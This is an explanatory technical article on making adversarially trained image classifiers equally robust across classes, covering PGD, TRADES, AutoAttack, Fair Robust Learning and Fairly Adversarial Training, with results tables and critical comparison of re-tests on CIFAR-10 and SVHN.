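# Training image classifiers to be equally robust across classes: calibrated margins, fairness-aware objectives and their costs

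## Adversarial training and the gap between classes

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. An adversarial example is a picture altered slightly, within a set limit, so that the classifier gets it wrong, although a person would usually notice no difference. The most widely used defence is adversarial training, which trains the network on such altered pictures. It makes classifiers considerably harder to fool, but it does not protect all classes equally. Most of this research uses CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, six of animals and four of vehicles. An adversarially trained network typically withstands attacks on most pictures of automobiles but on few pictures of cats, even though it trained on equally many of each. Researchers call equal robustness across classes "robust fairness".

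### The min-max objective and PGD

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form. They begin with what the attacker may do. For an image x with true label y, the attacker may add any perturbation δ that changes no pixel by more than ε, the perturbation margin. On CIFAR-10 the usual margin is 8/255, or 8 steps on a brightness scale that runs from 0 to 255. Training then means solving

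$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

where θ stands for the network's parameters and L for the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the true label a low probability. The inner maximum is the attack: find the permitted perturbation that does most damage. The outer minimum is the training: find parameters for which even that damage is small. If the loss is low at the worst permitted perturbation, it is low at all of them, which is why the formula amounts to a security guarantee. In practice nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so the guarantee is only as good as the attack that stands in for it.

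That attack is usually projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one step several times:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient ∇L gives, for every pixel, the direction of change that raises the loss. The sign function keeps the direction and discards the size, so each pixel moves by the same amount α. The projection Π then moves any pixel that has left the margin back to its edge. For example, suppose a pixel has brightness 100, the margin is 8, the step is 2, and the attack starts from a random point inside the margin, such as 105. If brightening raises the loss, the first step moves the pixel to 107. The second would move it to 109, but the projection brings it back to 108, the upper limit of the margin.

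For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues applied seven such steps to each training image every time it was used, then updated the parameters on the perturbed images. This lowered accuracy on unmodified test images to 87.3%, from 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training. The adversarially trained network's accuracy was 56.1% under a single-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Robust accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which attack was used to measure it.

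### TRADES

The price on clean images is the starting point of Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split the error under attack into two parts. Natural error is the share of images that the network already gets wrong without an attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right, but that lie so close to the decision boundary (the surface where the network's answer switches from one class to another) that a permitted perturbation can push them across. Their method, TRADES, gives each part its own term. In the notation of most later papers, the loss is

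$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\big)\Big]$$

Here f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two such lists differ. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises predictions that change under attack and does not use the true label.

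β sets the exchange rate between the two (Zhang and colleagues write it as 1/λ). When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 1 to 5 on a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network, robust accuracy under 20-step PGD went up from 44.7% to 50.6% and clean accuracy went down from 87.0% to 81.7%. Later work often uses β = 6. Nothing in either objective refers to particular classes: ε and β are the same for a cat as for a truck.

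### AutoAttack and the worst class

PGD takes little compute and works well in many cases, but it can fail, and a failed attack makes a network look robust. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace part of the problem to its fixed step size, because the result depends heavily on the value chosen. Another part comes from the usual cross-entropy loss, whose gradient shrinks towards zero when a network is very confident. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant doesn't change its decisions, but PGD may then have no gradient to follow. Because most papers tested defences with PGD or a weaker attack, a defence that happened to block only this kind of attack could pass these tests.

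Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that halve the step size when progress stalls and resume from the best point so far. One of these uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss that doesn't change when the scores are rescaled. FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. Square Attack uses no gradients, only the network's outputs on up to 5,000 trial images. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. On more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the published figure for all but two, and more than ten points lower for 13. Croce and Hein offered it as a minimum test and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that RobustBench, the leaderboard built on AutoAttack, is still the most widely used benchmark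 for robust models. It also finds that recent robust models still have much lower clean accuracy than ordinary ones.

An average over ten classes can hide one class with almost no protection. Papers on robust fairness therefore report worst-class robust accuracy alongside the average, and the difference between the two is the class gap. Readers need both figures because a method can shrink the gap just by lowering robust accuracy on the strong classes.

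The choice of attack matters even more for the worst class than for the average. Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, measured each class's accuracy under several attacks. For a network with standard adversarial training, moving from a single-step attack to PGD lowered accuracy by 9.6 points on automobile and 16.2 on cat. They also built a variant of PGD that rescales the output scores before computing the loss. Against one defence, this variant lowered average accuracy by 10.3 points and accuracy on deer by 24.9. Worst-class accuracy measured with a weak attack is therefore likely to be more inflated than the average.

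### The gap on CIFAR-10

Most later work starts from the measurements that Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) reported in *To be Robust or to be Fair*. They trained two PreAct-ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10, one in the ordinary way and one with PGD adversarial training, and tested each class with 20 steps of PGD at a margin of 8/255. They report errors, so a robust error of 82.7% means a robust accuracy of 17.3%. The table gives the two classes with the highest error and the two with the lowest error after ordinary training.

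| Class | Clean error, ordinary training (%) | Clean error, adversarial training (%) | Robust error, ordinary training (%) | Robust error, adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3 | 34.8 | 100 | 82.7 |
| Dog | 10.0 | 26.9 | 100 | 66.4 |
| Ship | 3.5 | 6.4 | 100 | 40.8 |
| Automobile | 1.8 | 6.1 | 100 | 34.3 |

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 23.5 points for cats and 4.3 points for automobiles, and raised robust accuracy by 17.3 points for cats and 65.7 points for automobiles. Before adversarial training, the classes were equally robust only because the attack succeeded on every image.

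A class's error after ordinary training imperfectly predicts its robust error after adversarial training. Deer and bird had clean errors of 6.1% and 6.4% after ordinary training, well below dog's, but their robust errors after adversarial training were 74.7% and 68.4%, both above dog's.

Xu and colleagues also repeated the experiment with TRADES, with a larger network (WRN28) and with SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. Their average and worst-class results follow, converted from errors to accuracies.

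| Training and network | Dataset | Average robust accuracy (%) | Worst-class robust accuracy (%) | Class gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, PreAct-ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 43.6 | 17.3 | 26.3 |
| TRADES (β = 6), PreAct-ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 50.7 | 22.4 | 28.3 |
| PGD, WRN28 | CIFAR-10 | 47.8 | 21.2 | 26.6 |
| PGD, PreAct-ResNet18 | SVHN | 53.6 | 26.3 | 27.3 |

A better training method and a bigger network both raised robust accuracy on the worst class, but they raised the average at least as much, so the gap did not narrow. All of these figures come from PGD attacks. Given what Tian and colleagues found about stronger attacks, AutoAttack would probably have lowered the worst class's accuracy further.

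It is not obvious how much of this disparity adversarial training itself causes. Xu and colleagues write that the disparity does not exist in ordinary training, where they call the differences between classes negligible. The gap in clean error between cat and automobile does grow from 9.5 percentage points under ordinary training to 28.7 under adversarial training, but cat has about six times the error of automobile in both cases. The wider gap could therefore be an existing inequality scaled up by a higher overall error rate. Xu and colleagues raise this possibility and respond with a theoretical model in which adversarial training shifts the decision boundary against the harder class.

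In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had already reported that ordinary networks show a smaller version of the same gap, with cat again the weakest class on CIFAR-10. Their main contribution was to test whether the profile of strong and weak classes depends on the architecture or the training settings. The profile was nearly the same across architectures, with a cosine similarity (1 would mean identical profiles) above 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and above 0.88 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. When they changed the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule or the weight decay, the similarity was above 0.97. This suggests that the ranking of classes comes from the data rather than from any particular network.

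Tian and colleagues extended the survey of adversarial training to six datasets. The largest difference between two classes was about 6 points on MNIST, a simple set of handwritten digits, but 40 to 50 points on the harder sets of small images and up to 80 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the variance between classes was 28 times as large after adversarial training as after ordinary training. They also showed that one class's robustness can depend on how the network is trained on another. Lowering β from 6 to 0.5 for dogs alone raised the robust accuracy of cats from 26.2% to 33.6% and reduced that of dogs from 43.0% to 34.1%.

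The ranking recurs across a wider range of published models. In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) scored 17 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench class by class and found cat the weakest in 76% of them. Models with higher overall scores also tended to have larger gaps between their best and worst classes. The score is a certified bound that involves no attack, and it covers perturbations limited in total size (the ℓ2 norm) rather than per pixel, so it is not comparable with AutoAttack figures. The link between overall score and gap size also needs some caution, because gaps tend to grow when all the scores grow.

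### Neither group fairness nor long-tailed data

The word "fairness" can mislead here. Xu and colleagues define their goal, equalized robustness, by requiring that the probability of a successful attack be about the same whatever the true label:

$$\Pr\big(\exists\,\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon:\ f(x+\delta)\neq y \,\big|\, Y=y\big) \approx \Pr\big(\exists\,\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon:\ f(x+\delta)\neq y\big)$$

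The form comes from research on discrimination, where the condition would be a person's race or gender. In the class-gap experiments, the condition is the image's class, such as "cat", "truck" or a house-number digit. The practical worry is safety, because an attacker can target the weakest class, which in a driving system might be pedestrians or a particular road sign.

Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, used one measure to study both kinds of division. They define robustness bias as some part of a dataset, whether a class or a group of people, lying significantly closer to the decision boundary than the rest. The exact distance is infeasible to compute for deep networks, so they estimated it from above with attacks and from below with randomized smoothing, a certification method. They trained their networks in the ordinary way, not adversarially. On UTKFace,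 a set of face photographs that the networks had to sort by age, pictures of people labelled black tended to be less robust than the others in all the models, and pictures of people labelled asian tended to be more robust. Nanda and colleagues consider guessing age from faces a flawed task and used it only as an illustration. The classes in this experiment were age brackets, each containing people of different races, so equal robustness across age brackets would not have implied equal robustness across races.

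The class gap also differs from the problem of long-tailed data, in which a few classes have many training images and the rest have few. The rare classes do badly because they have too few examples, and the usual remedies are to collect more, sample those classes more often, or weight each class's loss by the inverse of its frequency. On CIFAR-10 every class has the same number of images, so inverse-frequency weights are all equal and change nothing.

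Benz and colleagues instead weighted classes by accuracy rather than size. After each pass through the training data, they raised the weight of every class below the average accuracy by 0.05 and lowered the weight of every class above it by the same amount. This narrowed the gap between the worst class's robust accuracy and the average from more than 30 points to about 15. But average robust accuracy fell from 48.8% to 40.2%, and clean accuracy fell from 78.9% to 75%. The most vulnerable class gained around 7 points of robust accuracy, less than the 8.6-point drop in the average.

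## Fair Robust Learning: heavier weights and larger margins for hard classes

Benz and colleagues changed only the class weights. Xu and colleagues argued that this is not enough and also gave hard classes larger perturbation margins. Their method, Fair Robust Learning (FRL), fine-tunes an already robust network. They motivate it by explaining the class gap on a problem small enough to solve exactly.

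### Two Gaussian classes

The model has two equally common classes, −1 and +1, and each example is a list of d numbers. Each class follows a Gaussian distribution, centred at (η, …, η) for class +1 and at (−η, …, −η) for class −1. The standard deviation of class +1 is K times that of class −1, with K greater than 1. Class +1 is harder because more of its examples fall towards the other class.

A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b (the intercept), and answers +1 if the total is positive. Every number carries the same information, so the best weights are all equal and only the intercept is left to choose. Xu and colleagues show that clean error is lowest at

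$$b_{\text{nat}} = g(\eta) = \frac{1}{K^2-1}\Big[(K^2+1)\,d\eta - 2K\sqrt{d^2\eta^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(K^2-1)\,d\sigma^2\log K}\,\Big]$$

where σ is the standard deviation of class −1 and log is the natural logarithm. The decision boundary lies where the d numbers sum to −b. When the centres are far apart, the formula divides the distance between them roughly in proportion to the standard deviations, which gives the more scattered class more room.

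Now let an attacker change each number by up to ε, where ε is smaller than η. The most damaging change to an example of class +1 is to subtract ε from every number. For class −1 it is to add ε to every number. In effect, both centres move towards zero by ε. Minimising robust error is then the same problem as minimising clean error, with η − ε in place of η:

$$b_{\text{rob}} = g(\eta - \varepsilon)$$

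Since g increases with η, the robust intercept is smaller, and the boundary lies closer to the centre of the hard class. The hard class had extra room because the centres were far apart, and the attack shortens that distance. But the clean examples have not moved, so more of the hard class and fewer of the easy class now fall on the wrong side of the boundary.

Xu and colleagues illustrate this in two dimensions with η = 2, variances of 2 and 1, and ε = 0.5. For these values the formulas give an intercept of 0.56 for ordinary training and 0.35 for robust training. Robust training raises the hard class's clean error from 1.12% to 1.48% and lowers the easy class's from 0.76% to 0.50%. The average barely changes (0.94% to 0.99%), but the hard class's error goes from 1.5 to 3 times the easy class's. So the disparity can grow without a general rise in error, which the CIFAR-10 figures alone could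 not show.

### Limits of the linear model

In the model, minimising robust error can favour the easier class even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, but this does not establish that the same happens in a deep network trained on photographs. Xu and colleagues saw a similar shift of the boundary when they trained a small non-linear network, though they again used simulated data from two Gaussian clouds.

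In the model, adversarial training lowers the easy class's clean error, but on CIFAR-10 it raised the clean error of all ten classes, including automobile. Xu and colleagues address this mismatch in an appendix by adding many "non-robust" features, which differ so little between the classes that an attacker can reverse the difference. An ordinary classifier uses these features and a robust one has to ignore them, so both classes lose clean accuracy, and the hard class loses more. This corrects the prediction, but the unequal effect still depends on the assumption that the classes have unequal variances.

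That assumption fits CIFAR-10 poorly. *DAFA* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared each class's robust accuracy under TRADES with two possible measures of difficulty. Robust accuracy had no apparent correlation with the variance within the class, but a significant one with the class's average distance from the other classes. Ten classes are few for a correlation, but another experiment in the paper supports the same conclusion. A network trained on cats and four other animal classes had its lowest robust accuracy on cats, while one trained on the same cats and four vehicle classes had its highest on cats.

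A model with only two classes cannot represent one class being closer to its neighbours than another, because the distance between the two is the same for both. Lee and colleagues extended the Gaussian model so that this distance could vary, and proved that the disparity shrinks as the classes move apart. The argument about the shifting boundary still holds in the extended model. But variance seems to be the wrong explanation for why cats are hard. FRL does not depend on that explanation, because it works from measured errors.

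### Constraints, weights and margins

FRL looks for the network f with the lowest robust error among those that treat no class much worse than the average:

$$\min_f\; \mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \begin{cases} \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(f,i) - \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(f) \le \tau_1 \\ \mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f,i) - \mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f) \le \tau_2 \end{cases} \quad \text{for every class } i$$

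Here R_nat is clean error and R_rob is robust error, for class i or for all classes together. Xu and colleagues set τ₁ and τ₂ to the same value, either 5 or 7 percentage points. The limits restrict only how far a class's error can exceed the average.

The two constraints overlap, because an image that the network gets wrong without an attack also counts as a robust error. Extra weight on a class's robust error is therefore also extra weight on its clean error. To control them separately, Xu and colleagues borrow the split that TRADES uses:

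$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f,i) = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(f,i) + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bndy}}(f,i)$$

FRL applies the second limit to boundary error, R_bndy (correct answers that an attack can flip). After PGD training on CIFAR-10, cats had the highest robust error, but deer had a higher boundary error than cats (about 54% versus about 48%).

Each class has two multipliers, φ_nat and φ_bndy, which start at zero and act as extra weights on its clean and boundary errors. In every round the algorithm measures the errors on held-out images, 300 per class, and updates the multipliers:

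$$\phi^i_{\text{nat}} \leftarrow \phi^i_{\text{nat}} + \alpha_1\big(\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(f,i) - \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(f) - \tau_1\big)$$

$$\phi^i_{\text{bndy}} \leftarrow \phi^i_{\text{bndy}} + \alpha_2\big(\mathcal{R}_{\text{bndy}}(f,i) - \mathcal{R}_{\text{bndy}}(f) - \tau_2\big)$$

It then trains the network with the new weights and repeats. Suppose a class has a clean error of 25%, the average is 15%, and the limit is 5 points above average. The class is 5 points over the limit, so with Xu and colleagues' update rate of 0.05, its multiplier grows by 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. The weight keeps growing while the class is over the limit and shrinks once it is under. With 300 images per class, chance alone can move a measured error by about 3 points, more than half the 5-point limit.

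This part of the method is called Reweight. The other part, Remargin, changes the attack used in training. It gives class i its own perturbation margin and multiplies it in each round by an exponential factor:

$$\varepsilon^i \leftarrow \varepsilon^i \cdot \exp\big(\alpha\,(\mathcal{R}_{\text{bndy}}(f,i) - \tau_2)\big)$$

At an update rate of 0.05, a class whose error exceeds τ₂ by 10 points gets a margin 0.5% larger each round, or about 22% larger after 40 rounds. Unlike the multiplier update, the printed formula does not subtract the average error. Taken literally, it would enlarge every class's margin, since even automobiles had a boundary error of about 28%. Xu and colleagues describe the step as helping particular classes, so they probably meant to compare each class with the average here too. They capped all margins at 16/255, twice the usual value, because training on very large perturbations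 lowers clean accuracy.

### Why Xu and colleagues added larger margins

An experiment on the deer class in CIFAR-10 supports the second mechanism. Xu and colleagues trained a series of networks, weighting the boundary error of deer from 1 to 4.5 times as heavily as that of other classes. As the weight increased, the boundary error for deer fell, but the clean error rose.

The definition of boundary error makes this exchange possible. Suppose the network classifies a picture of a deer correctly, but misclassifies it under attack. If further training makes the network misclassify the picture even without an attack, boundary error falls by one image, clean error rises by one, and robust error is unchanged. The extra weight falls on the TRADES penalty, which ignores the true label and so can be just as low when a stable prediction is wrong.

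In a second series of experiments, they kept the weights unchanged and trained with margins for deer that were 1 to 2.5 times the usual size. The boundary error and robust error of deer both fell, and their clean error did not rise. Lee and colleagues explain that if a class has a larger margin than its neighbour, the network has to assign a wider region around each of its images to that class, which pushes the boundary towards the neighbour. The neighbour's region therefore shrinks. The deer experiment measured errors only for deer, so it could not show how the larger margins affected other classes.

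### Results on CIFAR-10 and SVHN

Xu and colleagues tested each half of FRL separately and together. They also tested a standard debiasing method that adds weight to whichever class has the highest robust error. The results below are for a PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with limits of 5 points, under PGD at 8/255. All figures are errors, so lower is better, and the worst class can differ between columns.

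| Training | Clean, average (%) | Clean, worst (%) | Boundary, average (%) | Boundary, worst (%) | Robust, average (%) | Robust, worst (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 15.5 | 33.8 | 40.9 | 55.9 | 56.4 | 82.7 |
| TRADES (β = 1) | 14.6 | 31.2 | 43.1 | 64.6 | 57.7 | 84.7 |
| TRADES (β = 6) | 19.6 | 39.1 | 29.9 | 49.5 | 49.3 | 77.6 |
| Standard debiasing | 19.2 | 28.3 | 39.2 | 53.7 | 58.2 | 80.1 |
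| FRL, Reweight | 16.0 | 22.5 | 41.6 | 54.2 | 57.6 | 73.3 |
| FRL, Remargin | 16.9 | 24.9 | 35.0 | 50.6 | 51.9 | 75.5 |
| FRL, both | 17.0 | 26.8 | 35.7 | 44.5 | 52.7 | 69.5 |

Compared with PGD training, the full FRL method lowered worst-class robust error from 82.7% to 69.5% and average robust error from 56.4% to 52.7%, but raised average clean error by 1.5 points. Compared with TRADES at β = 6, its worst-class robust error was 8.1 points lower and its average clean error 2.6 points lower, but its average robust error was 3.4 points higher. TRADES is arguably the better comparison, because FRL uses the TRADES penalty for boundary error.

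These figures support larger margins less than the deer experiment does. Reweight alone reduced worst-class robust error to 73.3%, slightly further than Remargin alone. Almost all of that reduction came from clean error, and the worst boundary error barely changed. With limits of 7 points, the two methods used separately were about equal, at 75.2% and 75.1%. Remargin was clearly better on a larger network, WRN28, where worst-class robust error was 78.8% after PGD training, 76.8% with Reweight, 70.5% with Remargin and 67.1% with both. But using both also raised average robust error on that network, from 52.2% with PGD training to 53.2%.

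On SVHN, the dataset of house numbers, the trade was better.

| Training | Clean, average (%) | Clean, worst (%) | Boundary, average (%) | Boundary, worst (%) | Robust, average (%) | Robust, worst (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 9.4 | 19.8 | 37.0 | 53.9 | 46.4 | 73.7 |
| TRADES (β = 1) | 9.9 | 18.6 | 39.1 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 78.3 |
| TRADES (β = 6) | 10.5 | 23.4 | 32.5 | 52.5 | 43.1 | 76.6 |
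| Standard debiasing | 8.8 | 17.4 | 39.3 | 54.7 | 48.2 | 72.1 |
| FRL, Reweight | 7.9 | 13.3 | 38.2 | 56.4 | 46.1 | 69.7 |
| FRL, Remargin | 9.2 | 17.4 | 39.7 | 49.6 | 48.9 | 67.0 |
| FRL, both | 7.7 | 12.8 | 36.2 | 51.2 | 43.9 | 64.0 |

The full method lowered both average clean error and worst-class error, and its average robust error was within a percentage point of the best baseline's. Xu and colleagues suggest that the worst classes gained enough clean accuracy to raise the average.

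However, FRL did not make errors as equal across classes as intended. On the CIFAR-10 test images, the full method's worst per-class clean error was 9.8 points above the average and its worst per-class boundary error was 8.8 points above, while the limit for both was 5. No variant that Xu and colleagues tested on this architecture kept boundary error within its limit on either dataset, with either setting of the limits.

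### Re-tests by other groups

The first re-test of FRL used the same kind of attack as the original test but found much worse results. In *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2022) ran the published code on a ResNet-18. FRL's worst-class robust error on CIFAR-10 was 80.6% with limits of 5 points and 76.2% with limits of 7, compared with 81.2% for PGD training and 73.8% for TRADES at β = 6. TRADES also had a lower average robust error than either version of FRL. FRL did reduce the worst-class clean error, from 31.4% after PGD training to 26.9%.

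Sun and colleagues object that FRL helps the weak classes by hurting the strong ones. Their evidence is mixed. They write that average robust error rose by 1.64 points with limits of 7, but in their table it fell by that amount, from 52.90% to 51.26%. Average clean error did rise, by 1.67 points.

Three later papers tested FRL with AutoAttack. *CFA* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports averages over five runs. *WAT* (Li and Liu, 2023) used a small and a large network. *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied FRL for 80 epochs (passes through the training data) to large networks that four methods had already made robust. The methods were PGD training, TRADES, MART, which emphasizes misclassified images, and TRADES with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which also perturbs the network's parameters during training. The table gives robust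 accuracies, so higher is better here. The figures from Zhang and colleagues are for limits of 5 points.

| Test | Network | Baseline | Average, baseline → FRL (%) | Worst class, baseline → FRL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | PreAct-ResNet18 | TRADES | 48.3 → 45.9 | 21.7 → 25.4 |
| *WAT* | ResNet-18 | TRADES | 48.6 → 45.9 | 21.7 → 26.1 |
| *WAT* | WRN-34-10 | TRADES | 51.2 → 49.0 | 20.9 → 28.6 |
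| Zhang and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | PGD | 52.5 → 47.0 | 24.4 → 33.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | TRADES | 52.5 → 50.0 | 23.2 → 35.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | MART | 51.0 → 49.2 | 22.0 → 31.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | TRADES with AWP | 56.2 → 46.5 | 25.8 → 27.7 |

FRL raised worst-class accuracy and lowered average accuracy in every row. The trade-off was best for the large TRADES network, where worst-class accuracy rose 12.2 points and average accuracy fell 2.5. It was poor for the network trained with AWP, where worst-class accuracy rose only 1.9 points and average accuracy fell 9.7, probably because FRL's ordinary fine-tuning undid much of what AWP had added. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) gives the same FRL figures as Zhang and colleagues for the two TRADES networks, to the second decimal, so it does not count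 as a further test.

Results for the same method also vary between research groups. On a WRN-34-10, Li and Liu measured 28.6% for the worst class, while Zhang and colleagues measured 35.4% after starting from TRADES. The 6.8-point difference is nearly as large as the whole gain Li and Liu found.

On the smaller network, Xu and colleagues had reported that FRL improved average robustness over PGD training by 3.7 points. Sun and colleagues found a smaller improvement of 1.6 points with limits of 7 points, and a slight loss with limits of 5. Zhang and colleagues, who used a larger network, found a loss with both settings. FRL still lowered their average from 55.9% to 50.4% when they tested with PGD, so the stronger attack does not explain the loss. A weak baseline in the original paper probably explains part of the difference. Xu and colleagues' PGD-trained network had an average robust accuracy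 of 43.6% under PGD. Wei and colleagues trained the same architecture and got 46.7% under the harder AutoAttack at the best point in training, but only 43.0% at the end. This late decline on test images is known as robust overfitting, and it leaves more lost robustness for fine-tuning to recover.

On the small network, Wei and colleagues got most of FRL's benefit from a much simpler technique, weight averaging (EMA), which tests the network with a running average of its parameters. It raised the worst-class accuracy of TRADES from 21.7% to 24.2% and its average accuracy from 48.3% to 49.7%. FRL with the same averaging reached 25.6% for the worst class, 1.4 points more than averaged TRADES, but its average accuracy was 3.6 points lower.

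The larger margins, FRL's most distinctive feature, contributed little under AutoAttack. In Li and Liu's tests, Reweight alone brought worst-class accuracy to 25.4% on the small network and 27.1% on the large one, and adding Remargin raised these figures by 0.7 and 1.5 points. Wei and colleagues think that larger margins mainly reduce robust overfitting. They trained networks with margins from 2/255 to 16/255, using the same margin for all classes within each network. Margins above 8/255 lowered the robustness of hard classes at the best stage of training and raised it only near the end. Their own method, CFA, therefore gives hard classes smaller margins. But because each network used a single margin, the experiment did not test FRL's approach of giving a hard class a larger margin than its neighbours. Zhang and colleagues object to larger margins for a different reason. They think the benefit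 comes from training against a stronger attack, which AWP can supply without changing the margin.

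## Fairly Adversarial Training: penalising the variance between classes

FRL gives individual classes larger margins. In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness*, Ma, Wang and Liu (2022) enlarged the margin for every class at once and concluded that stronger training widens the gap between classes. They proposed Fairly Adversarial Training, which adds a penalty to the training objective for unequal losses between classes.

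### Training at four margins

Ma and colleagues trained three networks on CIFAR-10 with PGD adversarial training, at margins of 4, 8, 12 and 16/255. They tested them at 16/255 and 20/255, at least twice the usual test margin. They used three attacks: FGSM, which takes a single gradient step, 20-step PGD, and C&W, which tries to push the true class's score below that of a rival class. As their measure of inequality they took the variance of robust accuracy across the L classes:

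$$V = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\big(a_i - \bar a\big)^2$$

Here a_i is the robust accuracy of class i, as a fraction, and ā is the average across classes. V is in units of 10⁻², so a value of 1 corresponds to a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. These are the results for ResNet50 at a test margin of 16/255.

| Training margin | FGSM, average (%) | FGSM, variance (10⁻²) | PGD, average (%) | PGD, variance (10⁻²) |
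|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 28.9 | 1.24 | 3.3 | 0.07 |
| 8/255 | 37.7 | 2.36 | 13.1 | 0.56 |
| 12/255 | 39.3 | 3.15 | 20.9 | 1.07 |
| 16/255 | 41.3 | 3.89 | 23.9 | 1.54 |

The average and the variance rise together. Ma and colleagues found the same trend with the other two networks, with TRADES and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. (For the largest network, WRN-32-10, the FGSM figures at 20/255 nearly repeat the PGD figures at 16/255, probably through a copying error.)

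They also give the robust accuracy of four classes for ResNet50 under FGSM at 16/255.

| Training margin | Cat (%) | Deer (%) | Horse (%) | Ship (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 12.0 | 17.5 | 39.9 | 34.2 |
| 8/255 | 10.9 | 16.7 | 49.6 | 53.5 |
| 12/255 | 8.9 | 13.7 | 50.4 | 60.4 |
| 16/255 | 7.8 | 13.7 | 51.4 | 62.4 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that adversarial training raises average robustness by sacrificing the vulnerable classes. Zhang and colleagues later cited the experiment as the discovery of a trade-off between robustness and fairness.

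### How much of the trend is a floor effect

Part of the rise in variance follows from the rise in average accuracy. When average accuracy is 3.3%, nearly every class is close to zero, so the classes can't differ much. Multiplying every class's accuracy by the same factor multiplies the variance by the square of that factor. Under PGD, ResNet50's average grew about sevenfold between the smallest and the largest training margin, so proportional growth would have raised the variance about fiftyfold, but it rose only about 22-fold. The standard deviation fell from roughly 80% of the average to about 50%, so the classes became more equal relative to the average.

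The FGSM results start further from the floor, but they support a trade-off for only one of the three networks, ResNet50, where the standard deviation rose from 39% to 48% of the average. The ratio fell from 47% to 44% for ResNet18 and stayed near 38% for WRN-32-10.

Shah and colleagues face the same difficulty in comparing published models. Of their five ImageNet models, the most robust had the widest gap between its best and worst class scores (1.23) and the least robust had the narrowest (1.13). However, the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality relative to the average, was lower for the most robust model (0.30) than for the least robust (0.45).

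A floor effect cannot explain the results for cats, where accuracy fell from 12.0% to 7.8% while the average rose by more than 12 points. With 1,000 test images per class, a drop of 4.2 points is about three times the standard error, and accuracy fell at every step. But Ma and colleagues do not report repeated runs, so it is unclear how much these figures vary between runs.

The drop may also be specific to FGSM, a weak attack. Ma and colleagues give no class figures for PGD, but the network trained at 4/255 averaged only 3.3% accuracy under it. If accuracy on cats was below that average, as it was under FGSM, it could not have fallen by 4.2 points and may have risen. Wei and colleagues' experiment with uniform margins is better evidence of a loss for hard classes, at least for the best stage of training.

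### The theorem and its assumptions

Ma and colleagues explain the trend with a version of Xu and colleagues' two-Gaussian model in which the classes can differ in frequency and in how far their centres lie from zero. Class +1 has centre (μ₊, …, μ₊), standard deviation σ₊ and probability α. Class −1 has centre (−μ₋, …, −μ₋) and standard deviation σ₋. A linear classifier minimises robust error at a training margin ε_train and is then attacked at a test margin ε_test ≥ ε_train. Ma and colleagues prove that if σ₋ ≥ σ₊, the variance between the two classes' robust accuracies increases with ε_train.

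When the two standard deviations are equal, the mechanism is easy to see. The best boundary lies away from the midpoint between the centres, on the side of the rarer class. Measured on the sum of an example's d numbers, the shift is

$$\frac{\sigma^2 \log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}}{\mu_+ + \mu_- - 2\varepsilon_{\text{train}}}$$

When the standard deviations are equal, a larger training margin shrinks the denominator and pushes the boundary further towards the rarer class. But if the classes are also equally common, the logarithm is zero and there is no gap at any margin. Ma and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that a constant K, which contains the logarithm, is positive. The theorem therefore needs either class imbalance, which CIFAR-10 does not have, or unequal standard deviations, as Xu and colleagues' model does. But within-class variance poorly explains which CIFAR-10 classes are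 hard.

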